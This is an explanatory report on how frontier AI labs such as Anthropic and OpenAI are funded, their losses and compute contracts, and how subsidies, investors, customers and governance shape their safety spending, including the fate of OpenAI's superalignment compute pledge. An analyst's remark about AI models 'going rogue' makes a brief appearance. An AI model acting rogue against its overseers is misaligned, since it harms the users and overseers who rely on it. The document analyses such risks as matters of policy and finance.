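# Can financial incentives steer AI labs that run on investor capital and lose money?

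## How frontier labs are funded and what their losses mean

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. The best-known independent ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do similar work inside bigger businesses. All of them need enormous amounts of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train models and run them for customers. For most of their history, OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more on compute and staff than they earned from customers, and investors have made up the difference.

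A government that wants AI labs to take more care over safety can require it or offer incentives, such as a tax credit for safety research, a prize for a safety result, a clause in a purchasing contract or a condition on access to compute. How a lab responds depends a good deal on its finances. A company that owes no tax on profits gets little from an ordinary tax credit, and a company with years of cash in the bank needs a grant less than one that must find new investors within months. Press reports of a lab's "loss" are a poor guide to its tax position or its need for cash.

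### Net loss, operating loss and cash burn

Anthropic lost about $42 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. It spent a little under three dollars for every dollar of revenue, so most of the loss did not come from spending.

The $42 billion is Anthropic's net loss, after every gain and charge. About $34 billion of it was an accounting charge, according to Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*, which cites Reuters' reading of the company's draft prospectus. Anthropic had raised part of its money through notes and similar deals that investors could later swap for shares. Until they swap, the company records the notes as debt and must keep re-estimating the value of that debt. When the share value rises, the right to swap becomes more valuable, so the recorded debt grows and the company reports the increase as a loss. The share value rose a great deal that year. *Anthropic*,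 a profile by the research firm Sacra, reports that investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion in September. No money left the company because of the charge. If anything, its size suggested that Anthropic could easily raise more.

An operating loss leaves out such financing items and counts only the amount by which running costs exceed revenue, so it is the figure to start with when judging whether customers are paying for the business. Anthropic's operating loss was $8.06 billion in 2025, up from $2.98 billion the year before. Its operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion went on compute and infrastructure.

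Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends in a period than its business brings in. It can be much smaller than the operating loss, because some costs, mainly pay in shares, use no cash, and because customers sometimes pay in advance while suppliers are paid later. Sacra puts Anthropic's operating cash flow at minus $2 billion for the first nine months of 2025 and plus $6.6 billion for the same months of 2026, when it still had an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Operating cash flow excludes spending on buildings and equipment, so Anthropic may still have been burning cash in 2026. But it can't have burned much, since the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

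OpenAI's 2025 accounts also need careful reading, because they contain three correct figures for the loss. The journalist Zitron, who saw the audited statements, reported revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). A $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants, partly offset by smaller items, brought the net loss to $60.35 billion. The $38.5 billion in the headlines excludes the $21.8 billion of the net loss assigned to other owners.

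### OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both lost billions on operations and relied on investors' money. By the third quarter of 2026, that was no longer true of both. Anthropic reported its third-quarter results in the filing for its share sale, which *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) covers. OpenAI is still private, and outsiders know about its quarter from investor documents and people who have seen them. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects the first reports, and *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) adds the Financial Times' figure for the loss including stock pay.

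| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | about 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating loss, stock pay included | $0.567 billion | about $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | profit of about $2.5 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | +15% | −109% |

The revenue figures somewhat overstate Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This should distort the gap in operating losses less, since a lab that records the full sale price also records the partner's cut as a cost.

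Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second, but its adjusted margin was still plus 15%. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for the reversal. Anthropic had bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at prices well above those in its multi-year deals, and had booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. The adjusted margin excludes those charges and stock pay. On revenue of $17 billion, a 15% margin is about $2.5 billion, so the exclusions improve the result by about $3.1 billion, of which $2.0 billion is for the donations and, by subtraction, roughly $1.1 billion is for stock pay. The adjusted margin still includes the short-term compute, which is the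 main reason it fell from 19% the quarter before.

The adjusted figure is the better of the two guides to what Anthropic can afford, because neither excluded expense uses cash that the lab could have spent on chips or researchers. Stock pay is still a real cost to existing shareholders, whose share of the company shrinks. The net loss is no guide to what the lab can afford, because $94 billion of the $104 billion lost over the first nine months of 2026 came from an accounting adjustment on financing agreements, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

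Even with stock pay excluded, OpenAI spent more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue in the quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the company's finances, that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure assumes that revenue triples, from $35 billion to about $105 billion. If revenue only doubled and costs did not fall to match, the burn would be far larger.

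The two companies' positions with investors also differ. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May, when its valuation reached $965 billion. It listed on the Nasdaq in November. The public offering raised a final total of $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders, and seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought another $26.0 billion of stock privately (Anthropic, 2026). The lower figure of $81.3 billion in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) excludes the private sale and the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy.

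Anthropic itself took in about $117.6 billion before fees. Added to the $132 billion or so it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, that makes roughly $250 billion, less whatever it has spent since. Its commitments total $895 billion, most of them contracts to buy or lease computing capacity in future years. New shareholders will have limited say in this spending because the founders keep control through a special share.

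OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, more than Anthropic raised in May. In early December it was still trying to close its next round, which it had scaled back to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and it had given investors more time to decide. The full $20 billion would cover less than half a year of cash burn at the current rate. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

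The description "loses money and runs on investor capital" therefore fits OpenAI well but Anthropic only in part. Investors are funding Anthropic's expansion, but revenue from its customers now nearly covers its operating costs.

### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind does not raise money in funding rounds. Its parent, Alphabet, made an operating profit of $40.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), enough to cover OpenAI's operating loss for the same quarter three times over. Alphabet's net income fell by 24% even as its operating profit rose by 30%, largely because shares it owned in other companies lost value, so net income can be a misleading measure of a profitable company's business too. Because Alphabet builds the lab's Gemini models into its search engine, cloud service and apps, outsiders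 cannot easily tell whether the lab would make or lose money by itself.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, pays for its models out of advertising in much the same way. xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, is a less clear case. It belongs to the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, overtaking its satellite internet business. Some of that revenue comes from leasing out computing capacity, for which SpaceX has reported deals with Anthropic and Google, so the total is a weaker sign of demand for Grok than it might seem.

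At labs like these, the parent's executives decide how much to spend on AI, weighing it against other uses of the group's profits. Outside investors influence that decision indirectly, through the parent's share price. A profitable parent also owes tax, so an ordinary tax credit has value to it.

### What counts as safety effort

Safety effort means the staff, compute and time that a lab uses to make its models less likely to cause serious harm. Staff test a new model for dangerous abilities, study how it works internally, train it to refuse harmful requests, or protect its files from theft. Their experiments use compute, and so do the filters that check customers' exchanges for misuse, which run for as long as the product is on sale. Holding back a finished model for two months of further tests, or deciding never to release it, is also safety effort, even if the lab hires no one.

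Delay may well be the most expensive of these, but it barely appears in a lab's accounts because they don't record revenue the lab never earned. The same is true of turning customers away. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Many of those customers may have done nothing dangerous, since a breach of commercial terms can be harmless. But if Anthropic cut them all off, the loss would appear in its accounts as slower growth rather than as a safety expense.

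Spending that does reach the accounts is hard to pick out as well. OpenAI's audited costs for 2025, in Zitron's report, fall under four headings:

- research and development, $19.18 billion
- cost of revenue, $7.5 billion
- sales and marketing, $5.73 billion
- general and administrative costs, $1.57 billion

None of these headings is specific to safety. A safety researcher's salary would presumably count as research and development, while the cost of running a misuse filter could count as cost of revenue. One per cent of research and development spending is $192 million, enough to pay for a large safety team, but a reader of the accounts could not tell whether that team existed.

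Reporting safety spending on a separate line would not show clearly how much a lab spends on safety, because much of the work also has a commercial purpose. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Protecting model files from theft guards against misuse and secures the company's most valuable property. One lab could defensibly count all of this work as safety spending while another counted none of it. Accountants have no agreed definition of safety spending, so outsiders have no audited figure for comparing labs. They have to rely on proxies such as the number of safety staff or the length of testing before a release, which can change even when safety effort does not.

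Labs describe themselves differently to different audiences. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its prospectus because it wanted to sound like a normal business to investors. A lab would probably play up that willingness in a document for a regulator or a claim for a safety subsidy. The prospectus does contain one admission that could worry investors. Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* that Anthropic warned its use of AI to speed up its own research may push its models' capabilities ahead of its safety measures. This warning is useful, but it doesn't quantify the company's safety effort.

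### The margin and additionality

A subsidy is worth paying for only if it changes what a lab does. Suppose a lab plans to spend $100 million on safety research next year. It has rejected one more safety project, which would cost $10 million, because its managers think the project is worth only $8.5 million to the company. If a government then offers to refund 20% of everything the lab spends on safety research, the project's net cost drops to $8 million, the managers approve it, and the lab's spending on safety research rises to $110 million before the refund.

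Economists would say that the refund worked "at the margin" because it changed only the decision about the shelved project. Additionality is the part of the subsidised activity that would not have happened without the subsidy, here $10 million of the $110 million in research. The government paid a refund of $22 million, or $2.20 for each extra dollar of research. Most of the refund, $20 million, was for work the lab would have done anyway. If the managers had valued the shelved project at $7.5 million, they would not have funded it even with the refund, and the government would have paid $20 million for no extra research.

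Those sums are tiny next to the labs' budgets. OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026 is about $123 million a day, so a $22 million refund would cover a little over four hours. It would matter even less to Anthropic and Alphabet. A subsidy of this size is too small to relieve any lab's finances, so it can work only if a safety project was already close to approval and was held back by its cost.

The government in the example also cannot see the $100 million baseline. It receives a claim for $110 million of research, and the managers have no reason to disclose what they would have spent without the refund.

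## How investors and compute contracts shape the budget

Whether managers approve another safety project depends on what else they could do with the money and chips. At OpenAI and Anthropic, earlier promises to investors and suppliers have narrowed those options. Investors value each lab on the revenue they expect it to earn years from now. The lab uses their money, and the prospect of raising more, to sign multi-year compute contracts. It must pay for most of these contracts whether or not the revenue arrives, so it has to keep growing or raise new capital, which is easiest when it is growing.

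Google DeepMind and Meta, with profitable businesses behind them, largely escape this cycle.

### From valuation to contract

Anthropic's valuation in May 2026 was about 21 times its annualised revenue for that quarter. The valuation OpenAI sought in December was about 31 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Both valuations make sense only if revenue multiplies, so investors react to any sign of slower growth. Mowshowitz noted that prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4% on news that it had grown 45% in three months. He thought the drop would have been larger if traders hadn't already known about the company's difficulties.

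Delay is expensive for a fast-growing lab. If holding back a model had delayed all of Anthropic's growth by two months, its third-quarter revenue would have been about 23% lower, a loss of nearly $4 billion. This is a deliberately extreme case, since most customers would have kept buying more of the existing models. But it shows why a lab growing this fast might prefer almost any other safety effort to waiting.

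High valuations also make the other forms easier to afford. Anthropic could have sold a 1% stake at the May price for more than $9 billion, far more than a large safety team would cost.

The labs spend most of the money they raise on compute, and they have to order it early because data centres take years to build. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little capacity, and might not earn enough to pay for it if it bought too much. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

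A company that follows this rule can usually expect to run short of compute, as Anthropic did in 2026. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst listed three options in a shortage: limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive compute elsewhere. Anthropic took the last option when it bought short-term compute in the third quarter.

During a shortage, safety research costs a lab more than the long-term contract price of the compute it uses. A better measure is the shadow price of compute, which is what one more unit is worth to the lab. Suppose a safety experiment uses compute that costs $10 million under a long-term contract and $15 million on the short-term market. If the lab is buying on the short-term market anyway, the experiment really costs it $15 million. A government that refunded 20% of the contract price would pay $2 million,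 or about 13% of the real cost.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic rents nearly all of its infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the $482 million that Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the $321.4 billion of leases that it had signed by 30 June and that had not yet started. Other companies own the buildings and chips, and Anthropic's promise to pay lets them finance the construction. The terms are strict, probably because a promise that Anthropic could withdraw would be of little use to a lender.

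Reuters reporters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September 2026. Their report, carried by KSL as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, put Anthropic's expected spending with six partners at $518 billion or more over a decade. For about 80% of this, Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay regardless of usage. Some of the amounts rose within weeks. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the October figure for SpaceX, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the November minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

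| Partner | September draft | Later filings | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | $121.3 billion | Minimum spend to July 2033; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion | Minimum spend to April 2036; similar shortfall terms |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | Non-cancellable unless Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
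| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | $161.2 billion | Equipment leases, non-cancellable except on default |
| SpaceX (xAI) | up to $84.5 billion | up to $120.5 billion | Runs through 2029; largely cancellable on 90 days' notice |
| AMD | over $20 billion | no new figure | Expected supply of capacity; AMD also agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock |

The September amounts add up to $518 billion. The first four contracts come to $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total, so the flexible 20% must be the SpaceX and AMD deals. Even the strict contracts protect Anthropic in one way. As Sean points out, Anthropic pays only as the provider delivers the capacity, so it can pay later if a data centre is late, but not if demand for Claude is weak.

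Later totals are larger because Anthropic kept signing contracts and because reporters counted different things. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the October filing showed $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure. The September total of $413.7 billion is similar only by coincidence, because it includes minimum purchases of cloud services. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts those purchases separately, at $475 billion or more. Leases and purchases together come to about $892 billion, and a week later Anthropic gave a total of $895.4 billion.

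Mowshowitz read the October filing as showing roughly $800 billion, which matches the same cloud purchases plus only the $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed by the end of June. Forlini's total of up to $567 billion is the $417 billion plus capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Some of that capacity must also be included in the cloud purchases, because the three amounts together would exceed $1 trillion. The latest total, from an amendment of 10 November, is $900.9 billion.

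The payments run until 2045, so the pressure is less immediate than the headline number suggests. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. Anthropic can meet that first year's bill comfortably, since its third-quarter revenue was running at an annual rate of $68 billion and it had roughly $250 billion in hand after its share sale.

These costs will be harder to cover after the first year. Anthropic projects that they will total $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which leaves about $381 billion for the 39 months after the first year, or $117 billion a year. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute in the first half of 2026. To keep that ratio with a compute bill of $117 billion a year, it would need annual revenue of about $213 billion, roughly three times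 the current rate. A year earlier, Anthropic had spent about twice its revenue on compute. The ratio fell because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity it had already ordered, and it would rise again if revenue stalled.

Anthropic's customers have not made matching commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay by usage, Kahn reports, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its own commitments. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend.

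These terms affect safety effort in two opposite ways. A lab that pays for compute by the hour loses revenue when it postpones a release, but it saves the cost of serving the new model. Anthropic would lose the revenue and still owe most of the bill, so its contracts make delay more expensive. But if Anthropic had set chips aside for the new model, it could use them for safety tests during the delay at almost no extra cost. This second effect is weak while demand for existing models exceeds what Anthropic can serve, because serving those customers would use up the spare chips, and it would be stronger in a slump.

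Either side can cancel the SpaceX contract, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. This gives Anthropic some room to cut back, but it also means Anthropic can't count on the capacity. The contract accounts for up to $120.5 billion, about 13% of the total.

### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has more to pay each year and less revenue to pay it with. 龙 (2026) reported in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, citing The Information, that OpenAI told shareholders it had committed an estimated $665 billion to cloud providers as of the end of 2025. The commitments run to 2030, and most do not appear on its balance sheet because companies generally record such a purchase only when the supplier delivers.

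Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments covers almost four times as many years as OpenAI's $665 billion. Through 2030, OpenAI's commitments average $133 billion a year and Anthropic's about $106 billion. There is no public information on how much of the $665 billion OpenAI could cancel, so some of it may be as flexible as Anthropic's deal with SpaceX.

OpenAI plans to spend more than it has committed to. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compared two figures that OpenAI gave to investors. In February 2026, OpenAI put its compute spending up to 2030 at around $600 billion. A July presentation gave $856 billion, but that figure covers both compute and infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from a wider definition. If the plan and the commitments cover the same kinds of spending, OpenAI had already contracted for more than three quarters of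 the plan before 2026 began.

Over the same months, OpenAI lowered its forecast of total cash burn for 2026 to 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Stan explains that spending can rise while cash burn falls because partners finance much of the construction. The forecast also assumes that revenue will grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year.

If revenue falls short, OpenAI will have to raise more capital, renegotiate with suppliers, or cut spending it has not already committed. Salaries, including those of safety staff, are easier to cut than a cloud contract. But a lab short of customers might also have idle chips, so it could run more safety experiments, though with fewer people to design them. A lab short of chips could hire safety researchers, but they would have to wait for compute. In late 2026, Anthropic was closer to being short of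 chips. OpenAI was short of cash, but no published figures show that it had chips to spare.

### Suppliers that invest and lend

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, own stakes in it, use its models and compete with it. Much of the money they invest therefore returns to them. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic, Anthropic rents Amazon's chips, and Amazon reports the rent as cloud revenue. Anthropic uses the chips to grow, which raises the value of Amazon's stake. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon booked a gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026.

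The chip company Broadcom can be both Anthropic's supplier and its lender. Anthropic leases equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Instead of paying cash, it can issue Broadcom notes, which are written promises to pay later, up to a total of $42 billion. Each note carries 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. At 9%, $1 billion of deferred rent would grow to about $1.56 billion over five years.

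Broadcom also guarantees $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion in debt held by a separate company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could lose money as a landlord, a lender and a guarantor at the same time.

The concern with supplier money is that it is a weaker test of a lab's prospects than money from an investor with nothing to sell the lab. Sellers often lend to their customers, though, and the practice isn't a sign of trouble by itself. Anthropic's revenue comes largely from businesses outside this circular financing. Outsiders also have trouble tracing the links between labs and suppliers. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' own filings and counted 18 relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. Akamai disclosed that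 Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it, but Akamai doesn't appear in Anthropic's prospectus.

Supplier money can also come with conditions that could affect safety effort. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends on how much capacity Anthropic takes up. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts. If Anthropic is close to missing a revenue target, postponing a release could cost it Google's money as well as sales.

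Suppliers, however, have little power as shareholders to press for speed. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its "strategic business partners" mainly hold Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. Suppliers exert influence through prices, funding milestones and chip deliveries.

### Where the compute goes

Anthropic's cost of revenue includes the cost of serving paying customers, so it sets an upper limit on how much compute spending went to serving them. In the first half of 2026, cost of revenue was $2.4 billion and total compute spending was about $9 billion, which puts that limit at 27%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) concludes that at least 73% went elsewhere, and collects figures for other periods.

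| Lab and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% | research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62% | everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73% | everything except paying customers |

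Kahn says Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research in the first half of 2026, but that is more than the company spent on all compute. The figure is probably its total research and development expense, including salaries.

The 73% includes research, but also free use of Claude and Anthropic's own use of its models, for example to write software. The shares measure dollars rather than chips, so a lab that paid more per chip for its customers' compute than for its researchers' would seem to do less research than it did. Comparing the two labs is also risky. OpenAI's research share fell between 2024 and 2025 while Anthropic's non-customer share rose, but Anthropic's share would rise if free use of Claude grew, even if research did not.

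These categories, like the headings in OpenAI's accounts, don't list safety separately. The only direct figure is Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, which Gan notes is based on best-effort labels for a single week. If that week was typical, and if nearly all of the 73% was research, Anthropic spent about $390 million on safety compute in six months, or 2.4% of its revenue. The true amount could easily be half or double that. Still, a delay a tenth as expensive as the extreme case described earlier would cost about as much as those six months of safety compute.

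Safety's share of compute can also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute quadrupled between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If its spending on compute for safety had stayed constant, safety's share would have fallen by three quarters. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give 20% of its compute to aligning superintelligent AI had this weakness, because it covered only the compute the company had secured by then.

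Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Compute for additional safety research must therefore come from customers or from capability research (work on more powerful AI models). Gan built a model to compare the two sources. Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately. Taking it from capability research delays both better AI models and the point at which that research is finished and its chips can serve customers. The larger capability research's share of compute, the less it slows when it loses one percentage point. In Gan's model, capability research becomes the cheaper source once its share passes 64%.

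Anthropic's 73% is above that threshold, though its true research share may not be once free and internal use are subtracted. The result also depends on how fast customers' benefit from extra compute declines, which Gan assumes rather than measures. Gan also measures cost by what customers lose, as a regulator might, rather than by what Anthropic thinks it gives up. Anthropic already appears to turn away some paying demand to keep compute for research, so Gan infers that it values a unit of research compute above the revenue the unit would earn from customers. If so, a subsidy based on the market price of compute would be too small to cover the loss as Anthropic sees it.

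### What investors reward

Critics of the labs often assume that investors push only for speed, and some evidence supports them. Investors pay for growth, Google can tie its funding to revenue, and Anthropic seems to expect investors to dislike any promise to slow down. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow frontier development unless the whole industry does, although it will accept outside evaluators inside the company. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to automate AI research.

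But investors also refuse to fund growth that they doubt will be profitable. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026, yet OpenAI struggled to close even its scaled-back funding round, so fast growth alone was not enough to attract investors. When the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, Reuters reported that stock investors were also worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible delays to data centres.

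When capital is scarcer, a lab can afford less compute, which can slow it down and may give it more time for safety work. But this doesn't reward the lab for being careful, because the investors' reported worries were about returns, and a lab could respond to those as easily by cutting its safety staff as by cutting its training runs.

Customers give a lab a more direct reason to take care. Rijo reports that about 250 customers each spent $10 million or more with Anthropic in the year ending September 2026. According to Dina, two customers brought in nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. A bank or software company that builds on Claude needs it to follow instructions, stay online and keep data private, and can leave quickly if it doesn't. Investors who care about growth should therefore want Anthropic to spend on those qualities.

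This evidence is indirect, since it shows only that customers could punish unreliability. Existing customers' spending grew about ninefold in a year, which suggests they cared most about usefulness. Buyers also have little reason to pay for protection against harms to other people. A company that uses Claude for accounting loses nothing if a stranger uses Claude to help design a weapon, unless the scandal leads a government to suspend the model.

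At the third-quarter rate, a suspension would cost Anthropic about $1.3 billion of revenue for each week without sales, while most of its compute bills continued. When Morningstar's interviewer asked about the frequent reports of AI models "going rogue", the analyst treated them as a real concern for investors. That concern evidently didn't keep investors away from the record public offering a few weeks later. They may have judged a costly incident unlikely, or decided that the low risk of one was worth taking at the price.

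Professional investors try to account for how a lab is run when they value it. PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance in a scorecard published before the prospectus, and said the score could fall between 5.5 and 8.5 once the details were known. But the open questions were about founder control, share classes and the company's legal structure, so an investor could answer all of them without learning how long Anthropic tests a model before release.

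The prospectus does give investors some information about safety, because a US company selling shares to the public must disclose the main risks to its business. In the November amendment, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, Rijo reports. According to Gan, it also disclosed that it had delayed releases and limited early access to models so that its safety measures could keep up.

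Such disclosure does not oblige Anthropic to act on the risk, and it helps protect the company from shareholders who might later claim that it misled them. It may still protect safety work a little, because shareholders have weaker grounds to complain if they read before buying that Anthropic holds back models and that the law requires it to weigh their returns against the interests of others.

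## How staff, founders and a stated mission affect safety effort

Anthropic's shareholders know the company may put other interests ahead of their returns. How often it does so depends on its executives and directors and, less directly, on its researchers. Many people in these roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and some took their jobs hoping to prevent one.

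How such a belief affects the budget depends on who holds it. A founder with enough votes can approve a costly delay without being removed by shareholders. Researchers can't approve one themselves, but a lab that loses a dozen of them may fall behind, because few people know how to train or test a frontier model. Both founders and researchers can cite a stated mission when they argue for chips for safety work, and the mission can protect directors if shareholders object to the lost revenue.

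OpenAI's best-known safety promise had a mission, a co-founder and scarce researchers behind it. By most accounts, the company still didn't keep it.

### The superalignment pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). The company promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which also invited researchers to apply, so the pledge was partly a recruitment offer.

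In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said the team never received anything close to the promised amount.

The shortage resulted from ordinary budgeting. OpenAI reassessed compute allocations every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra between reviews. Managers routinely turned down the superalignment team's requests, according to Kahn's sources, although its total was far below 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn's questions. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control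 a stronger one, but one source said it lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas.

According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Whether that broke the pledge depends on how OpenAI meant to count the 20%, and one of Kahn's sources said it never told the team. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. If the New Yorker's figure is a share of the same total, the team received at most a tenth of what it was due on the first reading, 20–40% on the second and all of it on the third. The team lasted only ten months, so a promise to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year would have been nearly useless to it.

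OpenAI had also promised the compute for work on superintelligence alignment, to which it expected "many teams to contribute". Compute that other teams spent on this work would therefore count toward the promise, but no public record shows how much they used.

No one disputes the wording of the pledge, the two resignations, the end of the team, or Leike's public complaint that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The percentages and the accounts of refused requests come from anonymous sources, though Kahn's sources all agreed that the team fell far short of 20%.

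OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied to Leike in a public post. They thanked him and called for "rigorous testing" of models in development, with less emphasis on theoretical work about future ones, but gave no figure for compute. In August 2024, Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. This version is much easier to meet because it could include the misuse filters on ChatGPT, which OpenAI would have to run anyway. The original commitment covered one research problem, which OpenAI treated as separate from work on the safety of current models.

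OpenAI also said it had folded the superalignment researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought critics were right to be sceptical but that the change might help. A safety researcher who works beside the people training the next model can spot problems early and may get compute as part of their project. But outsiders can no longer compare a safety team's compute with what the company promised.

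Most of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire Altman and Altman then returned. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Either way, only a senior person's influence could enforce the pledge. Refusing a request for compute cost OpenAI nothing that quarter and freed chips for other work.

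### Who controls the two companies

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic has to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware law, which governs both companies, leaves the balance largely to the directors, so they may accept a costly delay for safety but don't have to. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so a member of the public who thought Anthropic spent too little on safety could not.

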